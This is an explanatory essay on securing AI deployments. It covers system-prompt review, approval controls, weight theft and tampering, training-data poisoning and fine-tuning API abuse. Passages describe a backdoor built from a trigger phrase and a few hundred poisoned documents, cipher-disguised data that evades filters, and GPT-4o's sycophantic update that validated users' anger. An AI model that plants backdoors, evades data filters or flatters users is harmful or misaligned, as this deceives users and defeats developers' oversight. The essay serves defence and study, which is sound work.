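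xAI did publish prompts, but with gaps. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about offending people, which xAI itself blamed, did not appear anywhere in the history of its published prompts. He observed that xAI was updating the GitHub page by hand and recommended automatic publication whenever a new prompt goes live. Later in July xAI changed the prompts of its new model, Grok 4, and did post the change. By November 2025 the page covered several Grok products, including the bot on X, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). In April 2026, however, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. Either xAI had stopped by then, or he didn't count what it published.

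Published prompts also show only one of the ways a company can steer a chatbot. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) mentions tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The article suggests that xAI may have used further training or other adjustments, but this is a guess, and Grok may have changed for innocent reasons. A reader of the GitHub page couldn't have told which. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for more openness about such methods.

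xAI's most important promise was to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and it is the one with the least evidence. In its August 2025 risk framework, xAI (2025) lists system prompts among its safeguards but does not describe who may change them. The framework that xAI (2026) adopted in June 2026 adds least privilege, role-based access and regular access reviews, but still doesn't mention a second approver for prompts. xAI may well have one, since companies don't publish every internal control, but outsiders can't confirm it from these documents.

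### How much a second person adds

The earlier estimate for the firm's 29 accounts assumed each had a 1% chance of being taken over in a year. If that chance is 2% and takeovers are still independent, the result is 1 − 0.98²⁹, or about 44%, when every account can act alone. With six proposers and four approvers, it is about 11.4% times 7.8%, or 0.9%.

Doubling the risk to each account has nearly quadrupled the two-person figure, from 0.2% to 0.9%, because both numbers being multiplied have roughly doubled. Similarly, a firm that halves the risk to each account, say with better login security, cuts the two-person risk to about a quarter. The formula slightly overstates the risk because it counts an attack as successful if the attacker takes over the proposer's account in January and the approver's in December, even if the firm had recovered the first account by February.

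The assumption of independence errs in the opposite direction, and by much more. Here is what happens to the 0.9% when it fails in a few ordinary ways:

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of an unauthorised change |
|---|---|
| 29 accounts that can each act alone | 44% |
| One of 6 proposers and one of 4 approvers, all independent | 0.9% |
| The same, but one proposer and one approver share a laptop | 2.6% |
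| The same as the independent case, plus one emergency account that can act alone | 2.9% |
| The same as the independent case, plus a 0.1% chance of collusion for each pair | 3.2% |

If the shared laptop has the same 2% risk of being taken over as an account, the total risk is at least 2%, because an attacker who takes over the laptop controls both a proposer's and an approver's account. An attacker who takes over a shared password manager or login system can control all ten accounts. Approvers should therefore use their own devices and confirm each approval with a physical security key, which a remote attacker cannot press.

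The risk of collusion adds up because six proposers and four approvers make 24 possible pairs. The 0.1% figure is invented, and firms have no good way to measure the real rate. Collusion may also matter less than carelessness. If an approver accepts everything within ten seconds, a dishonest proposer, or an attacker who has taken over a proposer's account, doesn't need to recruit them. The chance of a bad change being approved is then close to the 11.4% chance of getting one proposer, and the second person adds almost no protection. A firm can check for this by occasionally submitting a request with a deliberate fault and seeing whether the approver refuses it.

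An *emergency account* lets one person bypass the normal process when it has failed. One such account contributes most of the total risk even though it is hardly ever used, and a second would raise the total to 4.8%. A firm that needs an emergency account should have only one, keep its password and security key in a safe, have every login alert several people, and change the password after each use.

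### Emergencies

One objection to requiring approval is that it slows down urgent safety fixes. If the assistant starts revealing customers' addresses at 3 a.m., the time spent looking for a reviewer harms the users the rule is meant to protect.

Most of that delay is avoidable, because the person on duty rarely needs to write anything new. The firm can approve certain actions in advance, such as restoring the last good version or switching the assistant off. One person may then take either action at any time, and a reviewer checks the decision the next working day. An attacker who takes over that person's account can cause an outage or restore the previous version, but cannot insert their own instructions. This is much less dangerous than letting one person edit the live prompt in an emergency.

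Restoring the previous version may bring back a security flaw that the new one fixed, so the firm has to remove unsafe versions from the list that one person may restore. Sometimes every earlier version has the same problem, and switching the assistant off would also do harm, for instance if people rely on it to report a gas leak. The firm then has to write new text, which a second person must review. A reviewer on call can read a one-line prompt change in a few minutes, and the full tests can then run while the change is live for a small share of users.

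Skipping the staged release to save time is risky, even when the change seems harmless. In December 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, was rushing to protect customers from a critical flaw in React, a popular tool for building web pages. It released the main fix gradually. When an internal testing tool did not support the fix, engineers switched the tool off through a separate configuration system that had no gradual release. They expected no effect on customers, but the change caused a 25-minute outage that affected 28% of the company's web traffic, as reported in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)*.

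The urgent fix had gone through the careful release process, but the small side change had not. Cloudflare later built a system that, by default, releases configuration changes gradually, monitors them and can roll them back automatically. The equivalent for an AI system is to put changes to filter settings and tool permissions, even those that seem minor, through the same release process as changes to the prompt.

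### Approved changes that were still bad

The controls described so far are meant to ensure that the right people approve a change and that the live system runs what they approved. Those people can still approve a bad change. No one evaded a review when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, but the update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

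The update combined several changes that had each looked good alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately could not have shown this, so reviewers need results for the exact combination that will be released.

OpenAI's standard tests of the combined model generally looked good, and so did an *A/B test*, in which OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it launched the model because users in the trial liked it. Their ratings were a poor way to detect sycophancy, since people tend to enjoy flattery. A staged release that relied on the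 same ratings would have had the same weakness.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model. The prompt change was new text written under pressure, so pre-approving only rollbacks would not have covered it.

Ordinary bugs get through careful reviews too. In March 2026 Anthropic released a change to Claude Code that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A mistake in the code cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic says the change had passed several human and automated code reviews and several kinds of testing, and the bug remained until 10 April. When engineers later gave the faulty code and related code to two of the company's models, the newer Opus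 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. An AI reviewer can therefore be a useful addition, but a firm should test it on the firm's own past mistakes before relying on it.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and A/B results were good. Our firm can easily adopt the same rule by adding a space for testers' doubts to its request form and requiring any reviewer who approves a change despite them to write down why.

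## Protecting the stored weights and the retraining pipeline

A careful release process covers only the changes submitted to it. It doesn't stop anyone from copying the weights out of storage. A model retrained on tampered data will also be approved and signed, unless the tests happen to reveal the problem.

### Copying the weights and altering them

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of the training without paying for it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief can also remove the model's safeguards, as anyone can with published weights, and the owner cannot get the copy back.

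Someone who alters a model's weights gains influence over everyone who uses it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The mildest form of subversion is political bias, which testers can find by asking enough political questions. Backdoors are harder to find because they stay dormant until a trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about future models with "secret loyalties", which would scheme for an attacker without any trigger, though they think current models lack the ability to do so.

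Theft and alteration of the weights need different defences. A thief has to get a very large file out, so the owner can defend against theft by limiting and monitoring outgoing data. This doesn't stop a saboteur, who doesn't have to get anything out. To protect against alteration, the owner has to restrict who can write to the files and keep comparing the running model's hash with the approved model's. Comparing hashes doesn't detect theft, because copying leaves the original unchanged.

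Crude alterations, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise, are easy to notice because the model's error rate jumps compared with earlier snapshots. Banerjee and Aarne are more concerned about a *model swap*, in which the attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the real one with it. Signed files are the main defence. Preventing theft also makes a swap harder, because a convincing substitute has to behave like the original, and the easiest way to make one is probably to start from a stolen copy.

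For a firm that builds its assistant on an open model, theft of the weights is a smaller risk than alteration. Anyone can download the base weights, so a thief would gain only what the fine-tuning added.

### Controls on storage and copying

An attacker needs only the worst-protected copy of the weights, so the owner should keep them in few places. A first step is to keep them off laptops. Some weights are still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. For stronger protection, RAND recommends a small number of centrally managed locations where employees cannot make extra copies, which prevents forgotten copies on test machines.

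The remaining locations still have to serve researchers and customers, so an intruder who gets into one may get the whole model. Protecting the weights against alteration can also make them easier to steal. Banerjee and Aarne would like developers to save a snapshot at every training step so that investigators can trace a change, but each snapshot is another file an intruder could take.

Encrypting the weights makes a stolen disk or an intercepted transfer useless without the key. However, the machine that runs the model normally has to decrypt the weights, and an intruder there can read them from memory. Anyone allowed to fetch the key can also decrypt them. Encryption also doesn't stop someone from deleting the file or pointing the server to a different one.

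Requiring two people to approve copying of the weights stops a lone insider, or an intruder with one stolen login, from getting a copy just by requesting it. RAND wants several people, including a senior one such as the head of information security, to approve each full copy, and would let only 20 people make copies.

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), joint guidance from government security agencies, advises organisations to limit all access to the weights, not only copying, to a set of privileged users with "two-person control" and "two-person integrity". *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) uses "two-person integrity" for a rule that two authorised people must be present at all times, which is stricter than having a second person click "approve".

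A researcher may be able to copy the weights without requesting a copy. RAND gives the example of harmless-looking code that reads out a single weight, which someone could run enough times to obtain the whole model. RAND therefore recommends that staff access the weights only through interfaces that the security team has checked for such abuse. This would rule out much popular software for debugging models and studying their internals, because that software gives full access to the weights.

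An attacker who controls several employees' devices could also propose and approve a change to one of these interfaces overnight. RAND proposes a delay of at least 24 hours so that others have time to notice the change and block it. Senior executives are another weak point because they can often override security controls, as Banerjee and Aarne point out. The approval system should refuse even the chief executive's request if no one else has approved it.

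An isolated network has no connection to the outside world, so a remote intruder has no direct way to send the weights out. People can still carry storage devices in and out, and states have spent years developing malware that crosses the gap between isolated networks and outside systems. Isolation also rules out selling access to the model over the internet.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for a non-profit task force that includes security staff from leading AI developers. The standard mainly covers models that a company uses internally, for example to automate its own research. Under the draft, the weights must stay in isolated zones, each inside a single building, where only tested and signed code may run. Large transfers between zones must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across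 several sites.

### Limits on outgoing data

A large model can take months to steal over a slow connection, which gives the security team time to notice the theft. The transfer time is the number of parameters (the individual weights) times the bits used to store each one, divided by the connection speed. A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. Sending it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

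A thief can shorten this considerably. RAND notes that models still work decently with 4 bits per weight, which halves the file. Many models also have parts that specialise in different inputs, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. The thief may also send pieces through several connections at once. The last column of the table applies an example limit from RAND, which allows data equal to at most 5% of the size of the weights to leave per year across all connections combined.

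| What the thief sends | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 5% of full size per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights at 8 bits | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 20 years |
| All weights at 4 bits | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 10 years |
| A quarter of the weights at 4 bits | 17 minutes | 12 days | 2.5 years |
| The same quarter, over ten such connections | 2 minutes | 28 hours | 2.5 years |

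Even a limit of 1 megabit per second could fail within two days if it applied to each connection separately. RAND advises owners to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than the file. The calculation also doesn't account for a thief who carries the weights out on a 1-terabyte drive, or for legitimate traffic, which uses up part of the limit but can also hide stolen data leaving the network.

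The 5% limit is about 12.7 kilobits per second for this model. If a token is about four bytes, that is roughly 400 tokens per second, enough to serve ten people at 40 tokens per second each but far less than a popular chatbot needs. Its owner could run many separate installations with a limit on each, but an attacker who got into 20 of them could take a different 5% of the weights from each and have the whole model in a year.

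The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about this control. Some called it incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both could be right about different systems. Thiergart and colleagues say that their own cap assumes the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave, and that owners need other controls where that isn't true. They also suggest ways to reduce the output, such as removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the protected zone.

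Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits on outgoing data. Its systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. These limits are weaker than a hardware cap, which works even if nobody notices the theft, but they are easier to combine with a busy public service. Anthropic hoped eventually to make the limits low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to finish before being caught. It also found the work useful because it had to learn how data was leaving its systems.

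Such limits do not prevent distillation, which requires only the model's ordinary answers. They also do not protect the ideas behind a model, some of which can leak in a brief conversation, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.

### Hardware that decrypts weights only for approved code

Ordinary encryption leaves the weights readable while the model runs. *Confidential computing* addresses this weakness by using a *secure enclave*, a hardware-protected computing environment whose contents the machine's operator cannot read.

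In the arrangement RAND describes, the enclave generates the encryption key and never releases it. Only code that the owner has audited and signed in advance can run inside the enclave. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only the answer. The chip can also prove what software it is running, which is called *attestation*. It hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key protected by the hardware. Another computer checks the signed hash before sending the chip anything sensitive.

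An administrator of the machine, or malware with an administrator's powers, then cannot simply read the weights from memory. The same hardware can also help detect alteration, because the owner can have it check that the running model matches the approved hash. Banerjee and Aarne recommend doing this check periodically, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel.

The protection depends on the approved code, because the enclave will run that code even if it has a flaw that lets it output the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker might get data out by combining several individually authorised operations.

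The hardware is not finished either. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that confidential computing was important, but the versions for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps, including that memory isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a protected environment in the computer's main processor, and that commercial designs still do not cover physical attacks. Chipmakers take years to develop new security features, so companies that will need them must ask early.

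### RAND's five levels

RAND groups its recommended controls into five security levels (SLs) according to the attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. From SL3 upwards, RAND also recommends several independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added controls |
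|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Access control, access logs, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort | Weights on servers only, outside security review |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few storage locations, approval by several people for copies, two layers |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four layers |
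| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation except for live service, eight layers |

RAND's security levels draw on interviews with 32 experts, who largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Their opinions on the top two levels ranged from thinking SL3 is enough against everyone to thinking no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought reducing access that far was unnecessary or impractical.

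RAND presents the levels as a guide, not a certification standard. The levels measure only protection against theft, so a company could meet SL3 and still let one employee add poisoned training data.

### What developers say about their own level

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists weight security in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* as one of the common elements it found in twelve companies' safety policies. A mention of security in a policy does not show how well the weights are protected, and developers seldom state a RAND security level.

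When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to model weights. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the aim as being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Level 3 here is on Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's. The controls mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers, which resembles RAND's SL3. But SL3 also covers insiders, and Anthropic said it still had to improve its defences against the more sophisticated ones.

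Google DeepMind's safety framework has recommended security for future models roughly in line with RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. Outsiders can't tell from this recommendation which level the company has reached.

A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, estimates that the leading companies are at roughly SL3, which would leave them vulnerable to attacks by states. The companies don't publish enough for anyone to check this estimate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the safety frameworks of five leading US developers sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. A customer or regulator who needs to know a company's level should ask for an outside assessment, including the results of attempts to steal the weights.

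*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* considers SL3 appropriate for current models because it should stop criminals from stealing the weights and publishing them. It says that real assurance would take SL5, but that even a safety-minded company should not adopt SL5 alone, partly because the company would then come under pressure from less careful competitors.

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible at the time. The task force behind the draft standard wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It plans for defending against an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It is unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. The firm with the customer-service assistant doesn't need this level of protection. RAND generally advises putting one level properly in place before spending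 on the next.

### Adding training data is change access

Training data shapes the next version of a model, so anyone with permission to add examples can change the model, even if they only label customer messages.

Anyone can add to some training datasets, because developers take much of the text for *pre-training*, a model's first and broadest stage of training, from the web. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that became training data for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Users could then get past the model's safeguards.

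An outsider like this cannot control whether the text gets through the developer's filters. An insider with access to the smaller datasets used in later training is more likely to succeed, because they can study the filters and write examples that pass. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably also vet these datasets less thoroughly.

Users also have a little power to change a model if the company trains it on their ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A group could prompt the model to give biased answers and then give each one a thumbs-up. An AI agent that prepares training data for its successor can also change that successor.

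### How few documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested the assumption in earlier research that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Such a requirement would protect large models, since even 0.1% of a huge dataset is a lot of text. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

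The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data at random. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. They compared the *perplexity* of the model's output (how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

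The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but the extra data did not weaken the attack. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter models.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger phrase. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, even those with a similar-looking phrase, so ordinary safety tests would not have revealed the problem.

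The figure of 250 isn't a universal threshold. The study tested gibberish, which is an easy behaviour to teach and measure, and models of up to 13 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the most capable ones. Backdoors can also fade with further training on clean data. In a separate experiment, such training slowly weakened a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. Still, the study is strong evidence against relying on the size of a dataset for protection.

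### Keeping poisoned data out

Filters alone are a weak defence against poisoned training data. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that this would still be only about 0.0003% of a very large model's training data.

The same filter would protect the customer-service firm much better. If the firm retrains on 50,000 conversations a month, the attacker would have to submit five times as many conversations as the firm uses. But no filter is likely to catch 99.9% of examples written to evade it. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned examples even after researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

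For each batch of training data, the firm should record the source, the date, who added it and every later edit or filter. If someone later finds a bad source, the firm can then tell which versions of the model were trained on its data. If a model generated the data, the record should name that model, because hidden traits can pass from one model to another through innocent-looking text when both come from the same base model. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* also recommends a catalogue of trusted sources and, for bought data, suitable contract terms. These measures do not prove that the data is clean, since an attacker may have poisoned a trusted source.

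Restricting who can write to the dataset limits the number of people who can poison it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring more than one person to approve changes, using storage that prevents anyone from overwriting existing records, and checking hashes regularly. The filters need the same protection, because an attacker could weaken them to let poisoned data through. A firm can test a filter by planting a few examples the filter should catch. These measures slow work down, and Banerjee and Aarne expect this to discourage companies from adopting them.

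Customers write the conversations that the firm trains on, so the firm cannot restrict access to the source. It can hold new conversations in a separate area until they pass screening, as Thiergart and colleagues require for all outside data, with people reviewing what the software flags. It can also limit how many conversations from any one customer go into a training run, so that an attacker needs many accounts.

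The last defence is to test the retrained model before accepting it. The firm can compare the old and new versions' answers, as it does for a prompt change, and investigate any unintended difference. This catches sabotage and broad bias, but is unlikely to catch a backdoor, because the testers don't know the trigger. Examining the model's internals can often reveal backdoors that such tests miss, according to Banerjee and Aarne, though it takes more expertise and attackers can design backdoors to evade it.

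The firm should therefore assume that it may discover a poisoned source only after release. Restoring last month's version won't help if that version was trained on the same source, so the firm needs to keep a signed copy of the last model it trained before adding each new source.

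## Deciding whether customers may fine-tune

An organisation that retrains its own model can at least choose who adds to the training data, but a company that sells fine-tuning lets its customers, most of whom it has never met, supply that data themselves.

### What a fine-tuning service does

To fine-tune a model, a customer uploads a file of examples, each pairing an input with the answer the model should give. The provider trains a copy of its model on these examples. Google Cloud describes this training, for its Gemini models, as adjusting the weights to reduce the difference between the model's predictions and the customer's answers. The provider then hosts the altered copy, and the customer uses it through an API without seeing the weights. Everyone else still uses the original model, so the main worry is that a customer will fine-tune a model in order to misuse it.

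Customers mostly want fine-tuning for a consistent tone, a fixed output format or better handling of specialised material. A few dozen examples can be enough for good results, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024).

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals because they are trained into its weights. The training rewards the model for matching the customer's examples, and it does nothing to preserve the refusals unless the provider adds something for that purpose. A customer can therefore weaken them by accident. *DataShield* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmless data could still recognise harmful requests but had become more compliant in general, so a provider can't assume that a customer whose model stops refusing is dishonest.

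*Surgery* (2026) puts the whole responsibility for safety on the provider, which trains and hosts the model. The firm with the customer-service assistant has no such provider, so it should test the assistant's refusals after every monthly retraining, even if it is sure that nobody has poisoned the data.

### The provider's choices

A provider can refuse to offer fine-tuning at all, or offer it with one or more of the checks below.

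| Choice | What it catches | What it costs | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | All misuse of the service | Revenue, and uses that prompts can't replace | Everyone |
| Screening the data | Openly harmful examples | Delay, and wrongly rejected data | Customers whose honest work involves sensitive subjects |
| Testing the finished model | A general loss of refusals, deliberate or not | Computing time, and wasted training runs | Customers whose harmless data weakened the model |
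| Vetted customers only | People who can't or won't identify themselves | Staff time for each application | Small firms, students, independent researchers |
| Monitoring use | Harmful requests and answers as they occur | Checks for as long as the model runs, and less privacy | Customers who can't let the provider read their traffic |

Content screening is the obvious first step, but it works poorly against anyone who tries to evade it. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2025) tested a standard OpenAI content filter on harmful requests disguised in seven ways. The filter caught no requests in six of the disguises and 0.2% in the seventh.

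The same kind of filter also flags innocent text. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) found that such a filter flagged almost 11% of the examples in an ordinary public dataset, including a passage about people's fear of death. When they hid a small share of harmful examples in this data, the filter flagged none of them.

A better filter may not solve this. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that any defence that judges examples one at a time is fundamentally limited, because every example in a harmful dataset can be harmless when read alone. Their argument also applies to monitoring that checks one request and answer at a time.

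Screening may be more useful against accidents. DataShield estimates before training which harmless-looking examples would push the model towards complying with harmful requests, so that the provider can remove them. A provider can also change the training itself, such as by mixing in examples of refusals. *Antibody* (2026) describes the difficulty as reducing the effect of harmful examples without making the model worse at the customer's task.

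Tests of the fine-tuned model catch a general loss of refusals, but the harmful models that Egler and colleagues tested often looked fairly safe on standard questions. The harm appeared only when the researchers adapted the questions to how each model had been trained. Testers have the same difficulty with backdoors.

Monitoring has an advantage over the other checks because it doesn't depend on the altered model. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that customers can't change separate classifiers, account limits or suspension as long as the provider runs the platform. Youstra and colleagues also trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while it processes a request. The probe was right at least 96.8% of the time on each of the seven disguises, including three that were not in its training data. A leading AI model told to watch for disguised content caught only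 46% in the worst case. However, they did not test the probe against attackers trying to defeat it, so a provider shouldn't expect the same accuracy in practice.

The case for vetting rests more on reasoning than on measurement. A customer who has given a real name has something to lose, and the provider can find them. But a vetted customer can still weaken the safeguards by accident, and someone who steals the customer's login also gets their approved status.

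### An AI agent as auditor

Egler and colleagues wanted to know whether an AI agent could do better by examining the data and the model together. Their auditor, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, can read the training examples and query the original and fine-tuned models side by side. It can also write code and run a set of 330 harmful requests, adapting them to what it finds in the data. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

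The researchers used OpenAI's service to fine-tune eight models with different attacks from earlier research and five with harmless data. They audited each model 20 times with each combination of tools, for more than 1,400 audits. With the best combination, the auditor flagged 56.2% of the audits of malicious models and 1% of the audits of harmless ones, and it caught every type of attack at least some of the time. With access to the training data alone, it flagged 23.1% of the audits of malicious models at the same false-alarm rate, so much of its success came from following up on what it read in the data.

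The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it rests on one false alarm in 100 audits, and those audits covered only five models. Even with 100 separate models, a true rate of 5% would be compatible with the result. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, detection fell to 6.2%, so whether the tool appears fairly useful or nearly useless depends on one audit.

The auditor gave high risk scores to some harmless models. One was trained on Kashmiri text and occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were of little use. Another was trained on data about proteins and disease, which the auditor misclassified as false medical information. A provider that automatically rejected such jobs would turn away biologists and speakers of less common languages.

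Egler and colleagues ran ten audits with two basic tools and gave the reports to another auditor, which investigated further and made the final decision. With no false alarms allowed, this raised detection from 5.6% to 49.4%. A single basic audit costs about $1 and their average fine-tuning job cost $120, so the ten audits and final review should add only about a tenth to the price of a job.

Later methods haven't solved the problem of false alarms. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that gets a fine-tuned model to describe what it has learned. On nine models with disguised harmful training, it identified the hidden behaviour 57.8% of the time. This figure isn't comparable to Egler and colleagues' 56.2%, because Shenoy and colleagues counted a success if any of five guesses was right and tested only one family of attacks. They also admit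 a high false-alarm rate, since the add-on tends to invent behaviours for models that have none of the ones it was trained to report.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents another method, which recovered harmful instructions from disguised training data in tests on two open models. *Localize-and-Detect* (October 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its original on a fixed list of tasks. It reports that the effects of harmless fine-tuning are hard to tell from those of poisoning, a difficulty Egler and colleagues also had.

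Tests may also overstate how well all these methods work. *Diff Mining* (2026) cites an argument that models fine-tuned narrowly for research are unrealistically easy to detect. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, auditing agents succeeded on average 51% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22% with the hardest. The groups differed in how the researchers had trained the models, and a provider can't choose how an attacker trains a model.

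### Why most alarms are false

Suppose customers submit 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 50 are malicious. The figure of 50 is made up, but 10,000 is modest for a large service. OpenAI said in 2024 that its customers had trained hundreds of thousands of models since August 2023.

An auditor that detects 56.2% of malicious jobs flags about 28 of the 50. It also flags 1% of the 9,950 harmless jobs, or about 100. Of the 128 flagged jobs, only 28, or 22%, are malicious. Most flags are wrong, even though the auditor rarely flags a harmless job, because there are far more harmless jobs than malicious ones.

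The result depends heavily on the true false-alarm rate and the share of malicious jobs, and no provider knows either number well. The second row below uses the 60.1% detection rate that Egler and colleagues found when they allowed a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Assumption | Malicious jobs flagged | Harmless jobs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 malicious jobs, 1% false alarms | 28 | 100 | 22% |
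| 50 malicious jobs, 5% false alarms | 30 | 498 | 6% |
| 5 malicious jobs, 1% false alarms | 3 | 100 | 3% |

A provider that rejected every flagged job would turn away 100 honest customers to stop 28 dishonest ones. A person should therefore review each flag before the provider refuses a job or closes an account. At two hours a case, the 128 flags in the first row would take one reviewer more than six weeks. At a 5% false alarm rate, it would take about six months.

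The reviewer needs the evidence as well as the score. Egler and colleagues' auditor often explains what it suspects and shows the answers that made it suspicious, so a reviewer can repeat the test. Without that evidence, a reviewer who has just cleared four innocent customers in a row will be inclined to clear the fifth. Planted cases can reveal this habit, as they can for people who approve prompt changes.

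Human review doesn't catch the 22 malicious jobs that the auditor missed. Attackers can also try again, and if each attempt has a 43.8% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.562³, or about 82%. In practice, the auditor will detect some attacks better than others, so an attacker may do worse than this, or much better after finding a type of attack it tends to miss. Reviewers should at least see a customer's earlier flags, and the provider still has to monitor the models it has approved.

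If vetting halved the malicious jobs to 25, the auditor would flag 14 of them and still flag about 100 harmless ones, so only about one flag in eight would be right. Reviewers would think the auditor had got worse, even though the service had become safer.

### OpenAI closes its service

OpenAI is ending *self-serve* fine-tuning, which customers can start without going through its staff. Under its published timetable, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will no longer be able to start new training jobs.

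Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions, along with the fine-tuned versions of each, on 14 January 2027. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 in the first days of that month will be able to use the result for little more than a week, unless they can arrange dedicated capacity with OpenAI's sales team. An earlier version of the timetable in OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and several other models.

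*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the closure to developers. OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than older ones, and that prompts are now cheaper and faster. As a result, it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". OpenAI doesn't mention misuse or security in the quoted explanation. The closure has the same effect as forbidding fine-tuning for security reasons, but that isn't evidence that OpenAI had those reasons.

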